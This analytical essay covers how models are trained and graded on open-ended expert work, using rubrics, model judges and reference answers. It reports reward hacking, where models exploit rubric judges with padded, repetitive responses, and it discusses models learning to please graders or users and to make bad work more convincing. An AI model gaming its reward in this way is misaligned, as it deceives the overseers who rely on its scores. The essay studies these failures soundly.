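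Some work can be checked fairly reliably, but checking it is expensive. A lawyer has to read a 400-page contract to know whether a summary of it leaves out an important clause. The cost will fall if models can do part of the reading.

Money helps much less when the outcome comes late. A contract may say what happens if a supplier goes bankrupt, but nobody will find out how good that clause is until a supplier does, perhaps ten years later. For other work, people disagree about what counts as success. Two good editors can rank the same essays in opposite orders, and hiring a third won't show which was right. Graders can also be fooled. A client reading a confident legal memo may not notice that a higher court has overturned the decision it relies on, so a model trained on clients' approval may learn to write confident memos whether or not they are correct.

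*Benchmarking Real Work*, a forum essay, calls a task "fuzzy" if its goal is unclear or success is hard to judge. It argues that long software projects contain more fuzzy work than existing evaluations do, and therefore gives less weight to trends in time horizons.

*LLM verification* (2025) makes a related distinction between properties that depend on human judgement and those that depend on facts outside it. For example, a paragraph's clarity depends on its readers, and a language model can learn to predict what they will think. But a drug's effectiveness depends on what happens to patients, so a model can estimate it from existing knowledge, but a trial is still needed to test it.

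### Checkers that compare meaning

When an expert has already written the right answer, the only remaining difficulty may be that a correct response can be worded differently. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60% of the mathematics questions in their exam data, and 45% of questions from a wide range of college subjects, had a single numerical answer that a rule could check.

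They replaced the rule with a language model that checks answers. It reads the question, the last line of the response and the reference answer, then outputs 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The simplest reward is this output. A soft reward also uses the language model's confidence, so a 1 with probability 0.8 gives a reward of 0.8, and a 0 with probability 0.8 gives a reward of 0.2. Doubtful cases therefore change the model being trained less than clear ones.

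Running a large checker on every attempt takes a lot of compute, so the team trained a small one. They ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with a 72-billion-parameter model as the checker, kept its 160,000 verdicts, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. The small checker then supplied rewards for training a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 new questions from each dataset. The scores below are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

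| Training | Mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, rule | 57.2 | 24.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, small checker, 1 or 0 | 62.5 | 27.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, small checker, soft reward | 62.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with no training on these questions | 47.4 | 22.6 |

The checker's advantage over the rule grew with more training data. In a separate comparison on the college questions, increasing the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions raised the score with the small checker from 30.8% to 35.0% but lowered the score with the rule from 26.2% to 16.9%, close to the untrained model's score.

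The smaller model beat one ten times its size, but this is less impressive because the larger model had not been trained for this test. Training a model to imitate the reference answers was enough to beat the larger model on the college subjects, though not on mathematics. The benefit of soft rewards disappeared with one of the three training algorithms tested. The 72-billion-parameter model used to train the checker also graded the final test, so the scores would not reveal any errors the two share. Its grades did agree closely with those of GPT-4o, a model from another company.

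The method still needs a reference answer for every question. Subject experts wrote the answers to the exam questions, though Su and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed version that answers from web users and other language models also worked. The method can therefore be used for questions in law, economics or medicine that have a known answer, but not for a request for a negotiating strategy.

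Like an answer key, the checker does not assess how the model reached its conclusion. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, tested 16 medical agents on 750 real patient cases. Up to one in five of their correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited. A checker that scored only the verdict would have rewarded those too.

### Rubrics as rewards

Good medical advice usually has to do several things at once, which a single reference answer captures badly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, split the judgement into a list of criteria. A strong language model reads the question and a reference answer, and writes a rubric of about seven or eight items, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training writes 16 responses, and a cheaper language model judges them against the rubric. With wⱼ as the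 weight of criterion j, and cⱼ as 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, the reward is

r = (sum of wⱼcⱼ) / (sum of wⱼ).

GRPO then compares the 16 rewards in the usual way. A checkable problem is the special case where the rubric has one criterion, "matches the reference answer". In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This version did better overall, although the weighted sum is easier to inspect.

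The team compared kinds of reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and testing it on 1,000 others. HealthBench is a benchmark of medical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall impression | 23.9% |
| Judge compares response with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
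| Rubric by a language model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone accounts for almost 8 of the 12 points between the worst and best rewards. A rubric written without a reference answer gains about as much, and combining the two adds another 4. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a language model wrote from a reference answer, so experts didn't have to write the criteria themselves, though their knowledge mattered here. The weights made little difference in another test, where the score was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them.

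GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded HealthBench, so the HealthBench scores could partly reflect skill at fitting answers to that model's grading. Results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, are more independent. There, training on science rubrics gave a score up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall impression. That gain is much smaller than the 31% on HealthBench.

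Rubrics reduce the expert time needed because an expert writes one rubric per question instead of reviewing every attempt. If writing a rubric takes as long as the $50 review priced earlier, rubrics for 20,000 questions cost $1 million. Having experts review 16 attempts at each question would cost $16 million for a single pass through the data. Rubrics therefore make training feasible on tasks where the only obstacle is the cost of expert review. They don't help when the outcome is known only much later, and when experts disagree about the standard, a rubric reflects only its author's view.

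### A perfect score for dangerous advice

One question in the team's medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. His base deficit, a measure of how far the blood is from its normal balance, is 40. In the reference answer, a full correction takes 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended starting dose is only about 150 mEq.

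The table shows how two invented responses score on a shortened version of the rubric, with the weights that Gunjal's team used in training. The first response follows the reference answer closely and warns against overcorrection, but ends by advising staff to inject the remaining 630 mEq at once if the patient is no better after an hour. The second points out that the numbers in the question are inconsistent. A standard formula estimates the base deficit from the acidity and bicarbonate readings, and for this patient it gives about 23, not 40. The second response therefore calculates a full correction of about 450 mEq, and also recommends starting with 150 mEq.

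| Criterion | Weight | Dangerous response | Careful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood readings | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Says that a base deficit of 40 is severe | 0.3 | yes | no |
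| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | 5.3 | **100%** | **81%** |

If both responses were in the same group, training would favour the dangerous one, even though the judge made no mistakes. The rubric has no criterion against a rapid injection because its author didn't think of one, and it penalises the careful response for correcting an error in the question. A judge giving one overall score might notice the last sentence of the dangerous response, but a judge scoring against the rubric has no reason to deduct points for it.

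Adding a criterion would fix this case, but only after someone had noticed the problem. Gunjal's team found that pitfall criteria written by a language model made no difference to the results, and suggested that anticipating a model's worst mistakes takes human experience. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compares a checklist of this kind to a program's unit tests, with two added sources of error: the judge may misread an item, and partial credit can reward an incomplete response. Partial credit can be especially misleading in medicine, where advice that meets nine criteria out of ten may still kill the patient.

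### Using the reference answer without a judge

Another group of methods removes the judge altogether. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, have the model write only its reasoning. A program then attaches the reference answer to the end and reads off how probable the model finds that answer:

reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning).

Suppose a model is asked whether, in English law, a shop can withdraw an offer it promised to keep open for a week if the customer paid nothing for the promise. The reference answer is "yes, because the customer gave nothing in return". The model might give this answer a probability of 0.3 after reasoning that notices the customer gave nothing, but only 0.01 after reasoning that treats the promise as binding. Training reinforces the better reasoning, and nobody has to judge whether two differently worded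 answers mean the same thing.

Long answers are a problem because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 35%, and a hundred-token answer about 0.003%. *RLPR* (2025) avoids this by using the probabilities of individual tokens. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses logarithms in JEPO, a method designed for long answers such as mathematical proofs.

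The model could reach the reference answer through many lines of reasoning, and ideally training would raise the logarithm of the answer's average probability across all of them. JEPO instead raises the average of the logarithms, which is easier to estimate and can never be larger than the logarithm of the average. For example, if two equally likely lines of reasoning give the answer probabilities of 0.64 and 0.04, the average is 0.34 and its logarithm is −1.08, while the average of the two logarithms is −1.83. Raising the second number therefore raises a lower bound on the first. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* explains that the resulting update has one part that resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, applied to the reasoning, and another that resembles supervised training on the reference answer.

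Zhou and colleagues report that their method matched or beat training with a model as checker on mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SuperGPQA, which are broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. It also needed less computing power. Tang and colleagues found JEPO as effective as RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers. JEPO did better on data that included proofs, where RLVR could use only the part with checkable answers. But one of the study's measures was the probability the trained model assigned to the reference solutions in the test set. JEPO trains for something close to this, and a model can assign a high probability to a correct proof without being able to write one.

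These methods need one good answer per question from a person or a stronger model. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* reports that one reference answer is enough even when several answers would be valid. This is plausible for a legal question whose known solution lawyers might phrase differently, but much less so for an essay or a business plan. There, sound reasoning could lead to an excellent answer that looks nothing like the reference and would earn almost no reward.

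### Training the judge

The most broadly applicable method trains a reasoning model to act as the judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) calls this RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. The judge is first trained on judgements whose correct verdict is known, with a verifiable reward for getting them right. The model in training then writes several responses to a prompt, and the judge reasons about them, compares them and assigns the rewards. An ordinary reward model scores responses without reasoning, which Aggarwal and colleagues think makes it easier to exploit.

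The team reports that RLLM did better than both RLHF with an ordinary reward model and RLVR with rule-based rewards. The comparison covered mathematics and physics problems, some of them hard to verify, and instruction-following tasks with no reference answer. The judge worked best when it was trained on responses from the model it would later grade. Trained this way, it provided better rewards than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that had no such training.

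Another of the team's experiments shows how much a checker's quality can matter. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers were complicated expressions, such as matrices and piecewise functions, and changed only the checker. The untrained model averaged 13.3% over a set of mathematics and science benchmarks. Training with a rule-based checker raised this to 16.3%, and training with GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 31.8%, but training with a small model built for checking answers lowered it to 9.5%. The small model had agreed with people on 83% of a set of difficult cases, and GPT-OSS-120B on 95%. When the team trained on problems with mostly numerical answers, all three checkers led to similar averages, between 28.7% and 30.5%.

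The team concludes that a slightly imperfect checker can do serious damage. But if the small checker's mistakes had been random, 83% agreement should have been enough for the model to learn something. The model ended up worse than it started, which suggests that it learned to exploit consistent mistakes in the checker, although the experiment didn't test this.

RLLM requires the least human work per task. Someone must still provide prompts and judgements with known verdicts, but a new task needs no reference answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues take a similar approach with Rubric-ARM, which trains a rubric writer and a judge together on preference feedback, for tasks that include creative writing. Both methods can score almost anything, but the scores may be wrong. RLLM's judge learns from cases with a known verdict and then grades cases without one, so the method depends on the judge's skill transferring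 between them. If skill at judging physics answers doesn't carry over to judging legal strategy, the rewards for legal strategy will be poor, and there will be no answer key to check them against.

### How models exploit a rubric

According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), every reward on a task without a verifiable answer is a proxy, which makes reward hacking much more likely. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how this happens with rubrics. Like Gunjal's team, theirs is mostly from Scale AI and used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much to run, so a developer could hardly use it on every attempt.

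For about 240 steps of training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, its scores on an unfamiliar medical benchmark rose under both the training judge and a stronger judge. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The decline was worse in science, where the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then the model was filling its responses with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response ran until it hit the length limit. Late in training, the training reward averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science, so a developer watching only that reward would have thought the runs were going very well.

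The two judges' curves move in opposite directions, which can't happen just because one judge scores every response higher by a fixed amount. The stronger judge is still a language model whose errors might change as the responses do, and no people graded these responses. However, the repeated headings and placeholder lists make exploitation the more likely explanation.

As a remedy, the team leaves out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All 16 responses to a question face the same shortened rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only when that criterion is in use. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 1 point in total, one on a single criterion and the other by 0.2 points on each of five. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 0.5 points, but the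 standard deviation is 0.5 for the first response and 0.22 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a single trick. The team offers this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which makes leaving out criteria at random less effective. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and leaving them out as a block raises this to 50%, and it improved the results further in the experiments.

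| Criteria left out | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the late averages cover steps 400 to 600. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Even with half the criteria left out, the science score fell 16 points from its peak. A developer with access to the stronger judge would have done better to stop ordinary training at the peak than to continue with dropout. The medical gains are small, given that each comes from a single run, and leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a worse result than leaving out none.

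A better judge would solve only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three frontier models to separate two kinds of failure. In the first, the training judge marks criteria as met when better judges do not. In the second, even strong judges applying the rubric prefer responses that judges without the rubric consider worse overall. Only a better rubric can correct the second kind, which includes the bicarbonate example.

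Some evidence also favours rubrics. *Chasing the Tail* traces the exploitation of reward models to their inability to distinguish excellent responses from very good ones, and reports that rubrics written to make this distinction substantially reduce the problem. This is compatible with the results from Scale, because a careful rubric can be harder to exploit than the alternatives and still fail if a model trains against it for long enough.

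### Rewards from real use

Dwarkesh Patel expects the work that deployed models do for users to become another source of training signal. He argues that laboratories are wasting their most valuable data, because only real use shows what organisations need and where a model goes wrong. He also doubts that skills from short practice tasks will carry over to work such as building a business. He sees a hint of this in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may get worse when they serve longer contexts than they trained on, but admits he may be reading too much into it.

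Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits, already trains on whether programmers accept its suggestions. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and all of them require the same kind of prediction, so the model can learn from them collectively even though it learns little from each one.

Patel imagines a more ambitious approach by the end of 2027, in which a model works alongside a user for a week and the user then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, training would build what the model learned that week into its parameters, perhaps through self-distillation. The model might also practise in simulations it has built of the user's work, which Patel calls "dreaming". Each round would improve the model at tasks close to those it could already do, so its skills would gradually spread well beyond the checkable tasks it started with.

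The weekly verdicts alone would not teach a model much. A million users giving one verdict a week would produce 52 million verdicts a year, about the number of requests Cursor Tab receives in three hours, and the verdicts would concern very different jobs. Patel's plan therefore depends on models learning a great deal from little experience, which is still an unsolved problem. The verdicts would serve mainly to select which weeks to learn from.

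Approval from users would make judgements less expensive to collect, since users would be reading the work anyway. It would help less with the other difficulties. A user who approves a contract today can't know whether it will survive a bankruptcy ten years later, and a client who can't spot an overturned precedent will approve the memo that cites it. Nothing in the plan stops a model from learning to satisfy its users even when that makes its work worse, as the models in the Scale study learned to satisfy their judge.

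### What this does to the evidence on transfer

Yin and colleagues could measure how far mathematics training improved conversation because they knew exactly what they had trained each copy of their model on. Outsiders usually don't know this about a commercial model. If a new release gives better medical advice than the last one, the improvement may have carried over from training on mathematics and code, or it may have come from training on thousands of medical rubrics or from better pretraining. Once developers train directly on graded open-ended work, progress in that work is no longer evidence of transfer from checkable tasks.

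Developers have used ordinary reward models for years to train on open-ended requests. Rubrics and model judges extend this training to expert work, where transfer would matter most. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

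The claim that models improve fastest where checking is cheap also becomes harder to test. Rapid progress in medical advice supports the claim if a rubric and a cheap judge count as a check, but is evidence against it if they don't. Human oversight depends on whether people can tell good work from bad. The bicarbonate rubric lets a developer score a response for a fraction of a cent, but it doesn't help a patient's family judge the advice.

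A convincing test of transfer would need open-ended tasks that the developer had never rewarded, either directly or through a similar rubric. A developer could run one by keeping a whole profession's work out of its graded training and then having experts mark the model's attempts at that work. Outsiders could run such a test only if developers published which kinds of work they had graded in training.

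## Are the open-ended abilities of leading models keeping pace?

Leading models have become better at open-ended work, but nobody has shown that they are improving as fast there as in mathematics and coding. In independent tests in 2026, they performed well below skilled people in research and in some professional work. But they were already better than champion debaters at persuading strangers by text.

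The question became a public disagreement in June 2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that every capability the company could measure had so far "followed the same curve", including ones that feel "squishier", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, and that they had not yet seen the curve bend. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, replied that abilities whose results are hard to check had improved less and might level off at a lower point. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a later interview, lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" among 14 mistakes he often sees in AI forecasts.

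Favaro and Clark accept that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. They also mention the possibility that more data and computing power alone can't produce a great researcher's judgement. But they suspect that models will learn "research taste", the sense of which problems matter and which results to trust, just as they learned to explain jokes and solve riddles after failing for a time. The disagreement is therefore about how fast these abilities are growing and how far they will go, and the weaknesses of current models don't settle it.

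Steady growth so far is weak evidence of where an ability will level off. Suppose two abilities both start at 1 and at first double at the same rate, but one levels off at 100 and the other at 1,000. On an S-shaped (logistic) curve, they would reach about 7.5 and 7.9 after three doubling periods, a difference that few benchmarks could detect. After ten periods, they would be at 91 and 506. Anthropic could be right that no curve has started to flatten, and Ord could still be right about where some of them will level off.

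### Anthropic's three measures

Three of Anthropic's internal measures are relevant to the claim about pace. They differ in what they grade, what does the grading, and how Anthropic chose the cases.

| Measure | Cases | Grader | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code | One fixed task | A timer and correctness checks | about 3x (May 2025) | about 52x (April 2026) |
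| Open-ended sessions | Employees' own work | A Claude model | about 26% success (late 2025) | 76% success (May 2026) |
| Next research step | 129 moments when a researcher took a detour | A Claude model that knows how the session ended | beat the person 51% of the time (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

These scales can't be compared directly. A speed-up is a multiple with no obvious upper limit, while the other two results are percentages capped at 100. The choice of unit can even reverse which ability appears to be improving faster. A program that took 100 seconds would take about 33 seconds after a 3x speed-up and about 2 seconds after a 52x one. Measured as the share of time saved, the result rose from 67% to 98%, a gain of 31 points in eleven months, which looks slower than the 50-point rise in open-ended success in six months.

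The speed test closely resembles RLVR. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model, then repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code while keeping it correct. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, so by April 2026 Claude was far ahead of people on this task. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and doesn't predict the speed-up of real training runs. The test is most useful for comparing models with one another and with a person on the same code.

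The session data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The open-ended category covers problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if Claude clearly completed the user's task without needing correction.

A rise from 26% to 76% multiplies the odds of success by nine. If these sessions followed METR's curve with its average slope of 0.6, Claude's time horizon would have had to grow about 13-fold in six months. Favaro and Clark put the doubling time of METR's horizons at roughly four months, which gives less than threefold growth over the same period. The calculation is crude because nobody has published a slope for these sessions, but it suggests that either ability at open-ended work grew much faster than ability at METR's software tasks, or something other than ability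 raised the success rate.

Employees may have raised the rate by learning which problems to hand over and how to describe them, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can move it in the short term. The judge may miss the same mistakes Claude does, and a flawed session can pass if the employee doesn't notice the mistake and correct it. But people tend to give a better tool harder problems, which could have lowered the rate.

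The results of many open-ended sessions are also easy to check. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Although nobody could have written out the solution in advance, it was easy to see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. Ord's claim concerns work that remains hard to judge after it is finished, so a high success rate on problems like this one doesn't count against it.

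The research-step measure comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic searched real sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed each Claude model only the work up to that moment and asked what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the 13-point gain over five months is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

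Anthropic picked moments where the person's choice could have been better, and it acknowledges that the results are therefore not a fair comparison of models and people. To check the judge, it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose a model wins 64% of comparisons when the person went wrong and 20% when the person did well. It would win half overall only if people went wrong about 68% of the time, which seems too often for experienced researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% therefore shows that Claude got better at avoiding other people's known mistakes, but not whether its judgement is as good as theirs.

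Favaro and Clark's other "squishier" example is code quality, for which they report staff opinion. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. This is evidence of improvement, but impressions from two dates are not enough to plot a growth curve.

### Research without a fixed target

*When AI builds itself* draws on work inside one company and uses that company's models as judges. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used outside experts instead. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An AI agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.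 Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access.

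The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". The team's collaborators had predicted a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance (the median guess). The agents did manage the engineering, however. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in the agent software. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

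The agents made poor decisions about what to try and when to give up. Both reviewers found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work. One of its reviewers, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

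Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over with a different approach. Anthropic's research-step measure would largely miss this failure because it scores one decision at a time. A model could usually choose a better next step than a person and still spend five days improving a project it should have abandoned.

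Kirgis and colleagues note that a dependable AI reviewer could speed up progress by supplying rewards for reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether theirs is dependable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A reviewer that rejects everything would be useless for supplying rewards, since every attempt would fail.

Two projects are a very small sample, since agents that succeeded at half of all such projects would still fail both a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, which the team discloses as a possible bias. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, many of the failures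 recurred, although the agent found a more realistic dataset and spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. Developers have since released several stronger models.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published an evaluation of newer models that relies much less on reviewers' opinions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) introduces InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently discovered and that the model has never seen. In this first round, the human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agent's best attempt achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

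A program can measure the results of these research tasks, as in Anthropic's speed test, but the agents still did badly. An agent gets a score only after it has come up with an idea and run an experiment to test it. Anthropic's speed test allows many quick attempts at improving one small program, but open-ended research is harder to search. Some of the agents' weakness there may therefore come from the difficulty of finding good ideas and the resources needed to test them, and would remain even if people could check the results perfectly.

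InnovationEval also sets a high bar because it compares models with SDPO, a published success. Most research ideas fail, so an ordinary researcher with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either. Anthropic's main test has the opposite bias, because it compares Claude with people at moments when they had made a poor choice. Neither test shows how a model compares with a typical researcher's usual performance.

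### Professional work

Tests of other professional work give similar results. Kelly Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that the institute expects of an employee, according to an entry dated 17 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they ranked highest on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

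A fixed pass/fail standard doesn't measure pace, though. A model could go from meeting a fifth of an employer's requirements to meeting nine-tenths and fail both times. Measuring pace requires graded scores for successive models on the same test.

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval are two attempts to do this. The Remote Labor Index takes real projects from freelancing platforms, and people grade an AI's finished work against a person's, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from ordinary occupations. Its internal successor, GDPval v2, uses longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra, released about eleven weeks earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2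 Sol gained 5.3 points over its predecessor.

Those are useful signs of improvement in work that has no answer key, but OpenAI made both the model and the test. The significance of a six-point gain also depends heavily on whether it starts from 20% or 85%. The gain can't show that skill has spread from mathematics and coding, because OpenAI trained the new model directly on parts of professional work, such as following professionals' templates for slides and spreadsheets. Training against rubrics could produce similar gains without any transfer.

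A benchmark can make a fuzzy task, such as legal work, gradeable. In Harvey LAB-AA, each assignment comes with a detailed brief, and a model must find the relevant facts across several documents and meet every requirement. One material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the mark to zero, so the scoring penalises mistakes that a client might miss. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. But the test depends on somebody setting out the requirements first, and part of a senior lawyer's skill is deciding what the brief should ask for.

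### Persuasion

Models have already overtaken experts at persuasion, which is an open-ended ability. There is no answer key for the best reply to someone who opposes a policy, but researchers can easily measure a reply's effect by asking people for their opinion before and after the conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did this in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and how much further the AI moved it.

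| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them received another eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments clearly did better than the AI.

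In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by about 21p per person compared with the control conversation. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years increased donations by less than 7p.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It still matched some of the best debaters in the world under those limits, so typing speed can't fully explain its performance. But the results provide no evidence that its individual arguments were better than theirs.

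The faster AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the team slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Thirteen data points are too few to make much of that difference. More worryingly, participants could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied, and false claims were as strongly linked as true ones to their feeling that they had learned a lot.

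The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

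These results count against any claim that models are weak at everything without an answer key. They fit the narrower view that ability grows where success can be measured, since a developer could measure changes of opinion and use them as a reward. That measure would not capture whether people's beliefs became truer or whether the donation was a good use of their money, so a model trained on it could become more persuasive without giving better advice. The experiments compared AI with people, not with older AI, so they show a high level of ability but not how fast it grew.

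### Slow growth or poor measurement?

Progress is hard to measure in abilities that are hard to check. If scores for legal strategy rise slowly, models may be learning it slowly, or the graders may be too unreliable to detect the improvement.

Noisy grading shrinks measured improvement just as it shrinks a training reward. If a grader passes 30% of bad work (f) and fails 20% of good work (g), a rise in the share of good work from 20% to 70% lifts the measured success rate only from 40% to 65%. This ability would appear to improve half as fast as one that improved at the same rate but was graded perfectly.

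Poor grading can create growth as well as hide it. The third row of this table shows a model that has learned only to make bad work more convincing, which raises f to 60%:

| Case | Work that is really good | Bad work that passes (f) | Good work that fails (g) | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Newer model that has improved | 70% | 30% | 20% | 65% |
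| Newer model that is only more convincing | 20% | 60% | 20% | 64% |

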